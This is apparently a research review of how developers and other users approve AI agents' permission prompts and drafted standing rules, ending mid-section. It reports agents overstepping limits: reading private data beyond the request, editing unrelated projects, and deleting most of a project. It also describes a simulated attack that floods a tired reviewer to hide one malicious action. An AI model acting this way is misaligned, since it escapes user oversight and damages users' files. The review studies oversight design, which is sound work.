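To measure how often reviewers catch bad advice from an AI, researchers have to plant errors, as in the mammogram experiment, because records from real projects can't show it. Similar experiments with AI review comments or code fixes are hard to find.

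The closest match is older and doesn't involve AI advice. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) recounts an experiment by Wyrich and colleagues in which programmers read three pieces of code and rated how easy they were to understand. A score from an invented measure of comprehensibility appeared beside the code, and the two groups saw different scores. Their average ratings differed by 1.29 standard deviations, which is a very large effect given that the measure was invented and the participants had read the code themselves.

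Readability is partly a matter of opinion, but programmers could test a claim that code has a bug by running the code. A false claim about a bug might therefore influence them less than one about readability. The breadth of a permission rule is more like readability, because someone has to judge how much is too much, and running the current command doesn't test that.

The same paper mentions Chattopadhyay and colleagues' field study of how biases affect developers. Of the actions linked to biases, developers were most likely to reverse those linked to fixation, a category that includes anchoring. So anchoring may do limited damage in programming, where developers often discover a bad decision as they work.

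### What happens after the merge

Fixes made after code is merged give some idea of what reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days. They looked for later changes to the same files, and used human judges and a language model to identify those that repaired a fault in the original. They found such a fix for 4.5% of the pull requests, and the odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects. Half of the fixes came within the first week. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote about 70% of the fixes.

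Pull requests that took more commits to finish were more likely to need a fix afterwards. Difficult changes probably need more commits and more fixes, so heavy editing isn't a sign that the final version is safe.

Revert rates vary much more between studies. Hua found that developers reverted 0.3% of merged pull requests within 30 days, while *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports a 6.1% revert rate for Codex, about half the rate for human-written code. Hua counted a revert only when a later pull request had "revert" in its title and identified the original, so differences in how the studies define a revert may explain much of this twentyfold gap.

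### From code changes to permission rules

Suppose an agent gives a programmer two drafts. One changes the script that publishes a website, and the other is a standing permission for `npm run deploy`, the command that runs the script. The script mistakenly leaves out a page, and the permission is too broad because it also covers the company's live site, which the programmer would want to be asked about.

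An automated test may catch the missing page before the programmer reads the code. In Hua's data, 85% of pull requests ran automated checks and 19% of those failed at least one, so roughly one in six of all pull requests had a failed check. If the tests miss the mistake, a visitor may report it, or a colleague may notice it while working on the same script. The programmer can then see exactly which lines changed and restore the old version.

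The rule, by contrast, causes no failure when the programmer accepts it, and colleagues have no reason to open its settings file. Deleting the rule is easy once someone thinks of it, but that won't retract an unfinished version the agent has already published. Bad code can also do permanent harm before anyone reverts it, so the rule and the code differ only in degree on this last point.

Many of the revisions that Watanabe and colleagues recorded had a trigger of this kind, such as a failed build, a style checker warning or a manual that no longer matched the program. Without those triggers, people would presumably have made fewer edits. The shares of Claude Code's pull requests that received further commits (38%) and a bug fix (18%) are therefore probably too high as forecasts for permission rules.

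Documentation is a closer parallel to proposed permissions than code is, because a misleading sentence in a manual rarely makes a test fail. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that developers accepted an average of 86.8% of the lines agents edited in documentation-related pull requests. In 34.5% of the accepted cases, no person later deleted anything from the files. The study warns that existing review practices don't automatically deal with unreliable documentation. It has no comparable figures for tested code, so it only weakly supports the idea that people edit less when no test fails.

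Editing could be more common for permission rules than for pull requests. By the time a pull request opens, the programmer and the agent may have revised the code several times, whereas an approval prompt shows the model's first attempt at a rule. More of these first attempts should need correcting, though users won't necessarily notice the errors.

The best argument against this pessimism is that permission rules are short. The typical pull request in Watanabe and colleagues' Claude Code sample added 48 lines and had a 355-word description, which a hurried reviewer will skim. A rule such as `git push` takes a second to read. A programmer who would miss one bad line in a long change might still object to a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`.

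This should help most when the wording shows how broad the rule is. It helps much less with `git push`, because those two words don't mention forced uploads. The 48 lines, by contrast, are tedious to read but show most of what the change does. People may therefore be quicker to refuse obviously reckless rules when the rules are short, but not much better at narrowing the rest. To test this, researchers would need to give the same programmers both kinds of draft, with faults planted in each.

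## What do people approve when an AI agent asks for permission?

Developers revise or reject a fair share of the code that agents write, but they rarely refuse an agent's request to act. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of approval prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

Neither number measures how carefully people read the prompts, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all routine requests. The rise of four percentage points could reflect less attention, better models or a change in who uses the product.

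The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex. That may be right, but people can also reject a plan over a matter of preference, such as which library to use, without having noticed any danger. They have less reason to hold a preference about a request to run `npm test`.

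Most refusals of single actions probably aren't about danger either. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If ordinary users refused only dangerous requests and caught the same share of them, a 3% refusal rate would require $0.03/0.136 \approx 22\%$ of all requests to be dangerous, which is implausibly high. Users must often be refusing for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach.

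### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people review approval prompts less carefully as they see more of them. The most direct evidence comes from the same experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

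Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Someone who clicks through everything reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more testers who were already careless. The testers also had no files of their own at stake. Still, fatigue can't fully explain why even the early figure is low, since those testers had seen only a few prompts.

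In ordinary use, people can avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

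Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This seems partly right, but the reasons for interrupting are mixed. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, and in 17%, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also covered only people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some of the trend may come from people eventually changing that setting.

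Interrupting the agent is also a poor substitute for setting a scope, because a user can interrupt only while watching, and a standing permission still applies when they are away.

### The rules that developers write for themselves

Anthropic's August figures suggest that people write broad rules even on their own, which makes it harder to blame a model's broad draft for a bad result. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

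Many of the rules that users wrote by hand hardly limited the agent. Anthropic says that 5% of users "allow any shell command outright" and another 43% have a rule covering a general-purpose program such as Python or Node, which can do almost anything a shell can. The wording is ambiguous. These could be percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad, or only of users who had made a rule, in which case about half did.

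Claude Code's automatic checking mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the checker. But it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches modes. Someone who returns to manual approval for closer control over a delicate task may therefore get back a rule that lets any Python program run without a permission prompt.

Saved rules also make one of Anthropic's comparisons harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. In manual mode, a command that matches a saved rule runs without a prompt, so some of those users may have allowed the harmful action through a rule they saved weeks earlier, rather than approving it at the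 time.

### Writing the rules before the agent starts

Developers tend to write rules after many interruptions, when they mainly want the prompts to stop. By contrast, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) tested people who didn't work in software, and some of them wrote rules before the agent had done anything.

Ting Yan's analysis included 113 people in the United States. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 scripted actions, which included sorting email, getting the user to the airport and tidying up the trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One was reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

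Participants used one of three permission designs:

- **Per-action approval.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** A model had decided beforehand which actions clearly fitted the request. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Self-written rules.** The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The screen had nothing preselected. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

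| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

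#### Where the protection was lost

Most of the rules, 114 of 140, were "ask", which didn't settle whether the agent could act. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. So participants personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

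By a rough calculation, the whole difference between the two groups came from the rule-writers saying yes more often when asked, rather than from the rules themselves. If the rule-writers had approved prompted actions at the per-action group's rate, they would have approved about 81 of the 199. Adding the 15 that ran automatically gives 96 of 245, so they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost exactly the per-action group's result.

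| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved under self-written "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
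| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

It isn't clear why people said yes so often. The approval rates in the table depend on the rules they had set earlier. Someone who chose "never" for private information wasn't asked about private messages, so the people who were asked were probably more permissive. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 40% figure includes every action that a "never" rule blocked.

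The rule-writers don't seem to have been rushing either. They spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, while the per-action group spent about 8, though that group's prompts included the five harmless actions. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so the later prompts seemed like a formality. Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so this is a guess.

Participants also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, everyone had answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had said "never" about an overreach action but then chose "ask" as the rule. When the prompt came, they approved 24 of the 56. Their "ask" rules therefore didn't reliably protect the limits they had stated earlier. Such a change may still be reasonable, because a real request contains details that a general question lacks.

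#### How much weight the result can bear

The four categories were coarse. "Sending or publishing" covered both a reply to a dinner host, which the user had asked for, and a public post about the trip, which they hadn't. "Ask" was a sensible choice because "allow" would have permitted the post and "never" would have blocked the reply. With more specific rules, people might have chosen "allow" or "never" more often.

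Coarseness is only part of the explanation. All the actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", though they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up that day.

The designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how many prompts they saw and what the prompts were about, so Yan's experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Participants spent about eleven minutes on a simulation with none of their own money or data at risk. Yan also added some participants to the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger (25 points) among the people recruited before that.

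Approving overreach also may not be a mistake. A user who never asked for a call to the airport may be glad of the offer, and saying yes authorizes it. The labels measure whether an action went beyond the original request, and some participants may have wanted more than they requested. But the gap between the groups remains even without the airport call, which nearly everyone approved. The per-action group approved the other six actions 32% of the time, and the rule-writers approved them 61% of the time.

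No group in the experiment received a rule drafted by a model, so the experiment can't show whether a draft would have done better or worse. But it does weaken the assumption that a scope protects people because they wrote it themselves. Participants who wrote their own rules had no draft or default to influence them, yet they ended up with less protection than people who wrote no rules. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so feeling in control didn't indicate how well protected they were.

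A model's draft would differ because coding agents normally propose rules that approve later actions in advance. Yan's rule-writers refused a third of the overreach actions that reached them. If an "allow" rule had covered those actions, the rule-writers wouldn't have been asked about them.

### Habit and deadlines

Approval logs can't show why people approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* asked software practitioners directly, interviewing 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose several descriptions of how they handle requests.

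| How respondents described their behavior | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People usually say they are more careful than they really are, so the true share of careful readers is probably below half. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited partly through online communities about software and AI agents, so they may have had stronger views on permissions than most users.

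In the interviews, the two main reasons for approving requests without much thought were habit and time pressure. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and eventually "stopped caring". Another said constant requests defeat the point of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". One developer with three hours left before a deadline described reading nothing, testing whether the result worked and shipping it.

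The researchers conclude that repeated approval shouldn't count by itself as evidence of what someone wants in future, because people can approve requests out of habit or haste.

Some systems learn from approvals, such as *Hedwig*, a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with a developer based on that developer's past decisions (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In tests, Hedwig treated an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer preferred fewer check-ins. Overall approval in Claude Code is 93% to 97%, so many users would presumably reach that threshold, including those who had stopped reading what they approved. Hedwig also factors in how carefully a developer reviews changes, which should help distinguish trust from fatigue.

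Practitioners examine some requests more closely than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Over half said they would never grant full administrator access. Some interviewees were wary of commands with wildcards, which make a standing rule broad. So people can approve routine requests carelessly and still set firm limits on those that frighten them, a strategy that works if dangerous requests are easy to recognize.

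Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. The permission allowed those changes because it was wider than the task.

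### Approvals behind damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what can follow from these habits, using 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a common name for letting an agent do everything without asking. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 come from GitHub, where users report software faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness that had caused no known damage.

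The researchers classified 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and they reviewed its work. A report could have several causes, involving the model, the software around it or the user's review. The user's review contributed to 105:

- In 80 reports, the user had arranged for actions to run without prompts.
- In 31, the user approved an action on the basis of a prompt that didn't make its effects clear.

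The two numbers add up to 111, so six reports must belong to both groups. Failures in the surrounding software were more common, contributing to 218 reports, and the model contributed to 168. It would therefore be unfair to describe these incidents mainly as user error. In many, the person's approval was the last of several safeguards to fail.

The counts don't measure how risky each habit is, because people write about an agent that wiped a drive but rarely about one that asked permission and was sensibly refused. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, but by Anthropic's figures 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The two percentages are only loosely comparable because they cover different products and periods, but they show why one can't judge the danger of automatic approval without knowing how many people approve everything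 without harm.

The reports are more useful for showing what a bad approval looks like. `python3 setup.py` seems routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. In another case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could delete duplicate files. The user wanted to allow only that clean-up, but the protection stayed off afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

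Zhong and colleagues also reproduce a Codex prompt that combines a confusing command with a proposed scope. A user has asked to replace one word in a file, `foo`, outside the project folder. Codex asks to run a multi-part script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and searches for the result. Below the script is the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

`sed -i` changes text inside existing files. The current request would change one word in one file, but the rule would allow `sed -i` edits to any file the user's account can modify. A person who gives up reading the script could still read the option below it, which is short and looks like a simpler description of the same action. To notice that the option allows more than the current request, they would have to know what `sed -i` does and that the rule doesn't limit which files it can change.

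### The missing count of edits

No published study seems to measure how often people edit a scope that a model drafted. The approval rates above are for single actions, Yan's participants started without a draft, and the practitioners described their general habits.

Michael and Roesner found that few research systems let people change a permission after granting it. The closest experiment with users tested ConLeash, which offers several scopes to choose from, so the results show which scope people pick but not whether they would rewrite a single drafted scope.

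Hedwig lets a developer type a rule in plain language, such as one forbidding changes to files used by the live product, then displays its interpretation for the developer to confirm before saving it. Shukla and colleagues evaluated how often the system checked in, using invented decision histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one, but they didn't measure how often real developers corrected an interpretation.

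In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, participants first decided whether to grant smartphone permissions. When a model had decided differently, the researchers showed them its choice and reasoning, and participants then preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. They may have learned something from the reasoning or deferred to it. The study concerns single requests, and participants had already made their own decision, which someone reviewing a proposed scope usually hasn't done.

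It isn't known how often users of the main commercial products accept a proposed rule as is. Anthropic's 97% approval figure doesn't separate people who approved one action from people who also saved a rule. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks. That figure combines two behaviors and counts anyone who did either at least once, so it can't show what share of proposed rules people accepted.

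A useful record would contain the rule offered, the rule saved and whether the two cover the same actions. It would need to distinguish people who refused the rule but approved the current command from people who were never offered one. It would also need to track changes to the settings file, because a developer might accept a rule for `git push *` and later narrow it by hand. A log of answers to prompts would miss that edit and count the rule as accepted unchanged.

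## Which designs help people correct a badly drawn scope?

We have little direct evidence about which designs would help users edit proposed scopes well, because nobody has published a count of how often users edit them. Researchers have tested user-written limits and menus of scopes with people supervising AI agents. The other designs are supported only by experiments with other kinds of decisions, tests without human users, or argument alone.

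| Design | Problem it addresses | Tested with people approving an agent's permissions? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scopes side by side | The only rule on offer fits badly | Yes, with 16 people | More options to read |
| A narrow starting scope | Anchoring and defaults favor a broad draft | Not on its own | More prompts |
| A preview of what the rule covers | The user misjudges the rule's coverage | No, only proposed | Reading time |
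| Deciding before the draft appears | Anchoring and automation bias | No, only on other tasks | Effort and some irritation |
| A proposal only after repeated approvals | Rules for one-off commands | No, only proposed | More prompts at first |
| Expiry, review and revocation | Rules outlast their purpose | No, though one test used agents alone | Renewing rules |
| Fixed upper limits | The user accepts a bad rule anyway | Partly, with the same 16 people | Some wanted actions need extra steps |

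### Several scopes side by side

The Antigravity user who wanted to allow `npm run test` permanently couldn't, because the menu offered only a broader permanent rule. ConLeash, which can widen a permission in one respect at a time, offers several scopes. When an agent tries to email a report, for example, the menu can limit both the folder attachments come from and the people who receive them.

Li and colleagues ran an experiment with 16 people to compare ConLeash with an ordinary prompt that offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow" for a whole tool. Each participant completed three tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing of tasks with interfaces.

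The tasks replayed recorded agent sessions. Two were harmless throughout. In the other four, the agent did the requested work and then went beyond it. In one of those four, it fixed a login bug and wrote a test, but then read a secret key outside the project and changed a file that configures the user's terminal.

Participants chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the tool-level "always allow" in the ordinary prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants chose "always allow" more often with ConLeash. Fifteen also preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a new prompt because participants' earlier approvals covered them.

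Participants rated both interfaces on five-point scales. Their median confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended was 5 with ConLeash and 3 with the ordinary prompt. They also rated ConLeash higher for understanding what they were authorizing (5 against 4), avoiding disruption (4 against 3) and making decisions quickly (4 against 3). The logs recorded when participants made each decision, but the paper doesn't compare decision times, so the only evidence on speed is participants' impressions.

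The menu led people to create more standing permissions, so it reduced the agent's overall freedom only if those permissions were much narrower. If people make the same number of decisions with either interface, the total risk from standing permissions falls when an average scoped rule carries less than $13.3/46.3 \approx 29\%$ of the risk of a tool-level rule. This seems likely if most people allowed searches of one folder instead of the whole computer, but Li and colleagues don't report which scopes people chose.

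They also don't report how often participants refused the harmful actions. ConLeash gave people another chance to stop the agent when it went outside an approved scope, but some may have approved a wider one. Before the experiment, only 3 of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. A scoped "always allow" also makes prompts go away, so choosing one doesn't prove a person considered its scope.

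The menu may still help people who don't read it, because a careless click does less damage when the available rules are narrow. Researchers could test whether it also improves judgment by shuffling the options and seeing whether people keep choosing the same scope or the same position on the screen.

One author supervised every session by video call, which could have made participants more careful than usual and more favorable to ConLeash. The supervision might explain why people who admitted to dismissing prompts with "always allow" chose it so rarely with the ordinary interface.

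### A narrow starting scope

A prompt could also start with the narrowest useful rule and let the user widen it. For `git push origin fix-login`, it would propose a rule that allows only that exact command, with buttons to widen the rule to all `git push` commands or all `git` commands.

A narrow draft reverses the direction of anchoring. In the earlier example, a draft covering all of `git` drew a cautious user towards `git push`. By the same calculation, a narrow draft would draw a user who wanted to allow all of `git` back to `git push`. The default effect would also favor caution, because a user who just presses Enter would save the narrow rule.

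A rule that is too narrow is also a less serious mistake than one that is too broad, as the earlier comparison showed. It is easier to notice too, because the user keeps getting prompts and so has a reason to widen the rule.

ConLeash builds its options from the narrowest up, so its experiment offers some support for this design. But Li and colleagues didn't compare it with the same menu built from the broadest option down, so they can't show how much the starting point mattered.

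But narrow rules can bring back approval fatigue, since they leave most prompts in place when the work is varied. Cautious rules have a similar effect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, and the time they saved on prompts didn't reliably make up for the time they spent writing the rules.

### How many prompts a person can review

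*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more activity than people can properly review. It warns that this can happen long before anything visibly fails. Running several agents at once makes this more likely, since they may all send requests to the same person.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how the number of requests might affect safety. In the simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach a certain number of reviews, $C$, and then becomes less reliable. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

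$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With a capacity of 25, for example, reliability starts to fall at the 26th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that a model had scored for risk. Actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Sending too few actions for review let the model's mistakes through, but sending too many tired the reviewer.

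| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These numbers shouldn't guide a real product. Turan chose the capacities and the rate of decline instead of measuring them in people, and acknowledges that the pattern follows from those assumptions. Also, about two thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's definition. Most requests in ordinary use are harmless, so the safest share to review would presumably be much lower.

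Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, so reducing the number of prompts can't be a complete solution.

The simulation is still useful for thinking about how broad a rule should be. Suppose a person with a capacity of 25 faces 100 prompts, with bad requests spread randomly among them. By Turan's formula, the person catches about 56% of the bad requests. With 50 prompts, they would catch 87% of those they saw. A rule that removed half the prompts would therefore help the person catch more bad requests overall if it hid fewer than about 36% of them.

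A rule for `git push` might meet that condition if most of the prompts it removes are for routine uploads, but a rule for all of `git` might not if it also removes prompts for the commands most likely to destroy work. So the best starting scope is the narrowest one that removes most of the pointless prompts, which may be wider than the exact command.

In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones that also needed review. With 50 harmless actions and a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When the policy sent only 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A similar flood of requests might lead a tired user to accept a broad standing permission, though the simulation didn't include standing permissions.

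### Previews of what a rule covers

Choosing among scopes doesn't help much if the user can't tell what each one permits. In the ConLeash experiment, Li and colleagues described four situations in which a tool-level "always allow" led to something the user hadn't intended. Most participants hadn't expected these outcomes, and their median level of concern was the highest possible.

A preview would show a few specific commands that the rule covers and a few that it doesn't. For `git push`, using Codex's method of matching words from the left, it might look like this:

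| Command | Would the rule allow it? | Reason to show it |
|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | Yes | The agent ran this last week |
| `git push --force origin main` | Yes | It can overwrite colleagues' work |
| `git -C ../site push` | No | An option comes before `push`, so the user will still get a prompt |
| `git reset --hard` | No | It discards unsaved work |

The forced upload is the most important example. The command with `-C` looks as if it should match but doesn't, which shows the user why some prompts will continue.

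Codex already has some of what such a preview would need. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, handwritten rules can list example commands under `match` and `not_match`, and Codex checks these when it loads the rules. But the model can't supply examples with the rules it drafts.

ConLeash does something similar when a user describes a prohibition in plain language. One call to a language model writes the formal rule, and a separate call writes test cases, such as an upload to the main branch that the rule should block. If the rule fails a test, the model has to revise it. Showing users a few of these tests would give them a preview of the rule's effects.

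A preview's usefulness depends heavily on which examples it shows. A model that overlooked forced uploads when drafting a rule may overlook them again when choosing examples. Code can avoid this problem by selecting past commands from the agent's log, but the log won't contain dangerous commands the agent has never run. A product could add a fixed list of risky variants for common programs. Even then, a preview for `npm test` couldn't show what the test script will do after someone changes it.

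No one seems to have tested previews of this kind on agents' permission rules. The best indirect evidence comes from research on explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A preview should also help, because reading four examples takes much less effort than working out a rule's coverage from scratch.

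Longer previews would probably work less well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The same study suggests showing in the prompt whether the user can undo an action, which would add only a few words.

Previews could also make checking worthwhile when most drafts are good. In the earlier calculation, with one bad draft in a hundred, a one-minute check saved $1.08 and cost $1. If a preview let the user check equally well in ten seconds, the cost would fall to about 17 cents.

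### Deciding before the draft appears

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. For a standing permission, users might have to answer "What should the agent be able to do without asking you again?" before they see the model's draft. They could then compare the draft with their own answer, which should weaken anchoring and automation bias.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each pictured meal and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

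Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others were given one of three forcing functions: they had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions | No AI |
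|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing functions more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than without its advice. Overall accuracy was almost the same as when the advice appeared immediately, so forcing functions may also have led people to reject some good advice, though the differences are too small to be sure. That could be an acceptable trade-off for permission rules, because rejecting a good draft usually leads to only a few extra prompts.

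The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly. Making people wait may therefore work about as well as making them answer first, but a permission prompt already interrupts the user, and a 30-second wait would be especially annoying.

Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 out of 5) than immediate advice (2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though not significantly. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its permission prompt by user satisfaction alone might therefore pick one that leads users to catch fewer mistakes.

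The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, forcing functions raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. For the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups got better at identifying the ingredient, so they differed mainly on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

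#### Newer results

Later studies are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written plans, which are closer to an agent's proposal. Its 214 participants received plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and in three of the tasks the plan contained an error. Before giving their final feedback, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed or failed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

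People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with people who answered "what if" questions, not with the control group. The questions didn't noticeably increase mental effort. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

In the paper's adjusted analysis, people who examined assumptions were less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback, which contradicts the raw results. The analysis also reverses which tasks people found easier, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that questions about assumptions are better than no questions.

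*AI Watchdog* also describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most pronounced among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Forcing functions may help people who know enough to find a better answer but do little for those who don't. If so, asking programmers which uploads they want to allow might help more than asking them to guess what a prefix covers.

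*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists 73 designs, drawn from 24 papers, for slowing people down. One makes programmers answer questions about AI-written code before they can use it. Another makes people hold down a button for longer if they wrote a short prompt. A permission prompt could similarly require a longer press for a broader rule, though nobody appears to have tried this.

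A product could use such a step only when someone chooses to save a rule, so that approving a single command would stay quick. Users might still get used to the step. Buçinca and colleagues tested each design on only a dozen scored questions per person, too few to show whether the effect lasts for months.

### Proposals after repeated approvals

A model could also wait until the user has approved several similar actions before it proposes a rule. This avoids proposals for commands that the agent will never run again, and gives the model more examples to base the rule on. However, the user has to answer a few more prompts first.

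*Let the Agent Do It?* warned that repeated approvals may reflect habit or haste. Someone who approves 97% of requests without reading them will approve five in a row with probability $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$. A system that proposed a rule after five approvals would therefore do so for most careless users.

A refusal is more informative than an approval. Suppose a user approves uploads to three branches and refuses a forced upload. The model could then propose an "allow" rule for ordinary uploads and a second rule that keeps the approval prompt for forced ones. This design is only a proposal, and many users refuse so rarely that the model would have little to learn from.

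### Expiry, review and revocation

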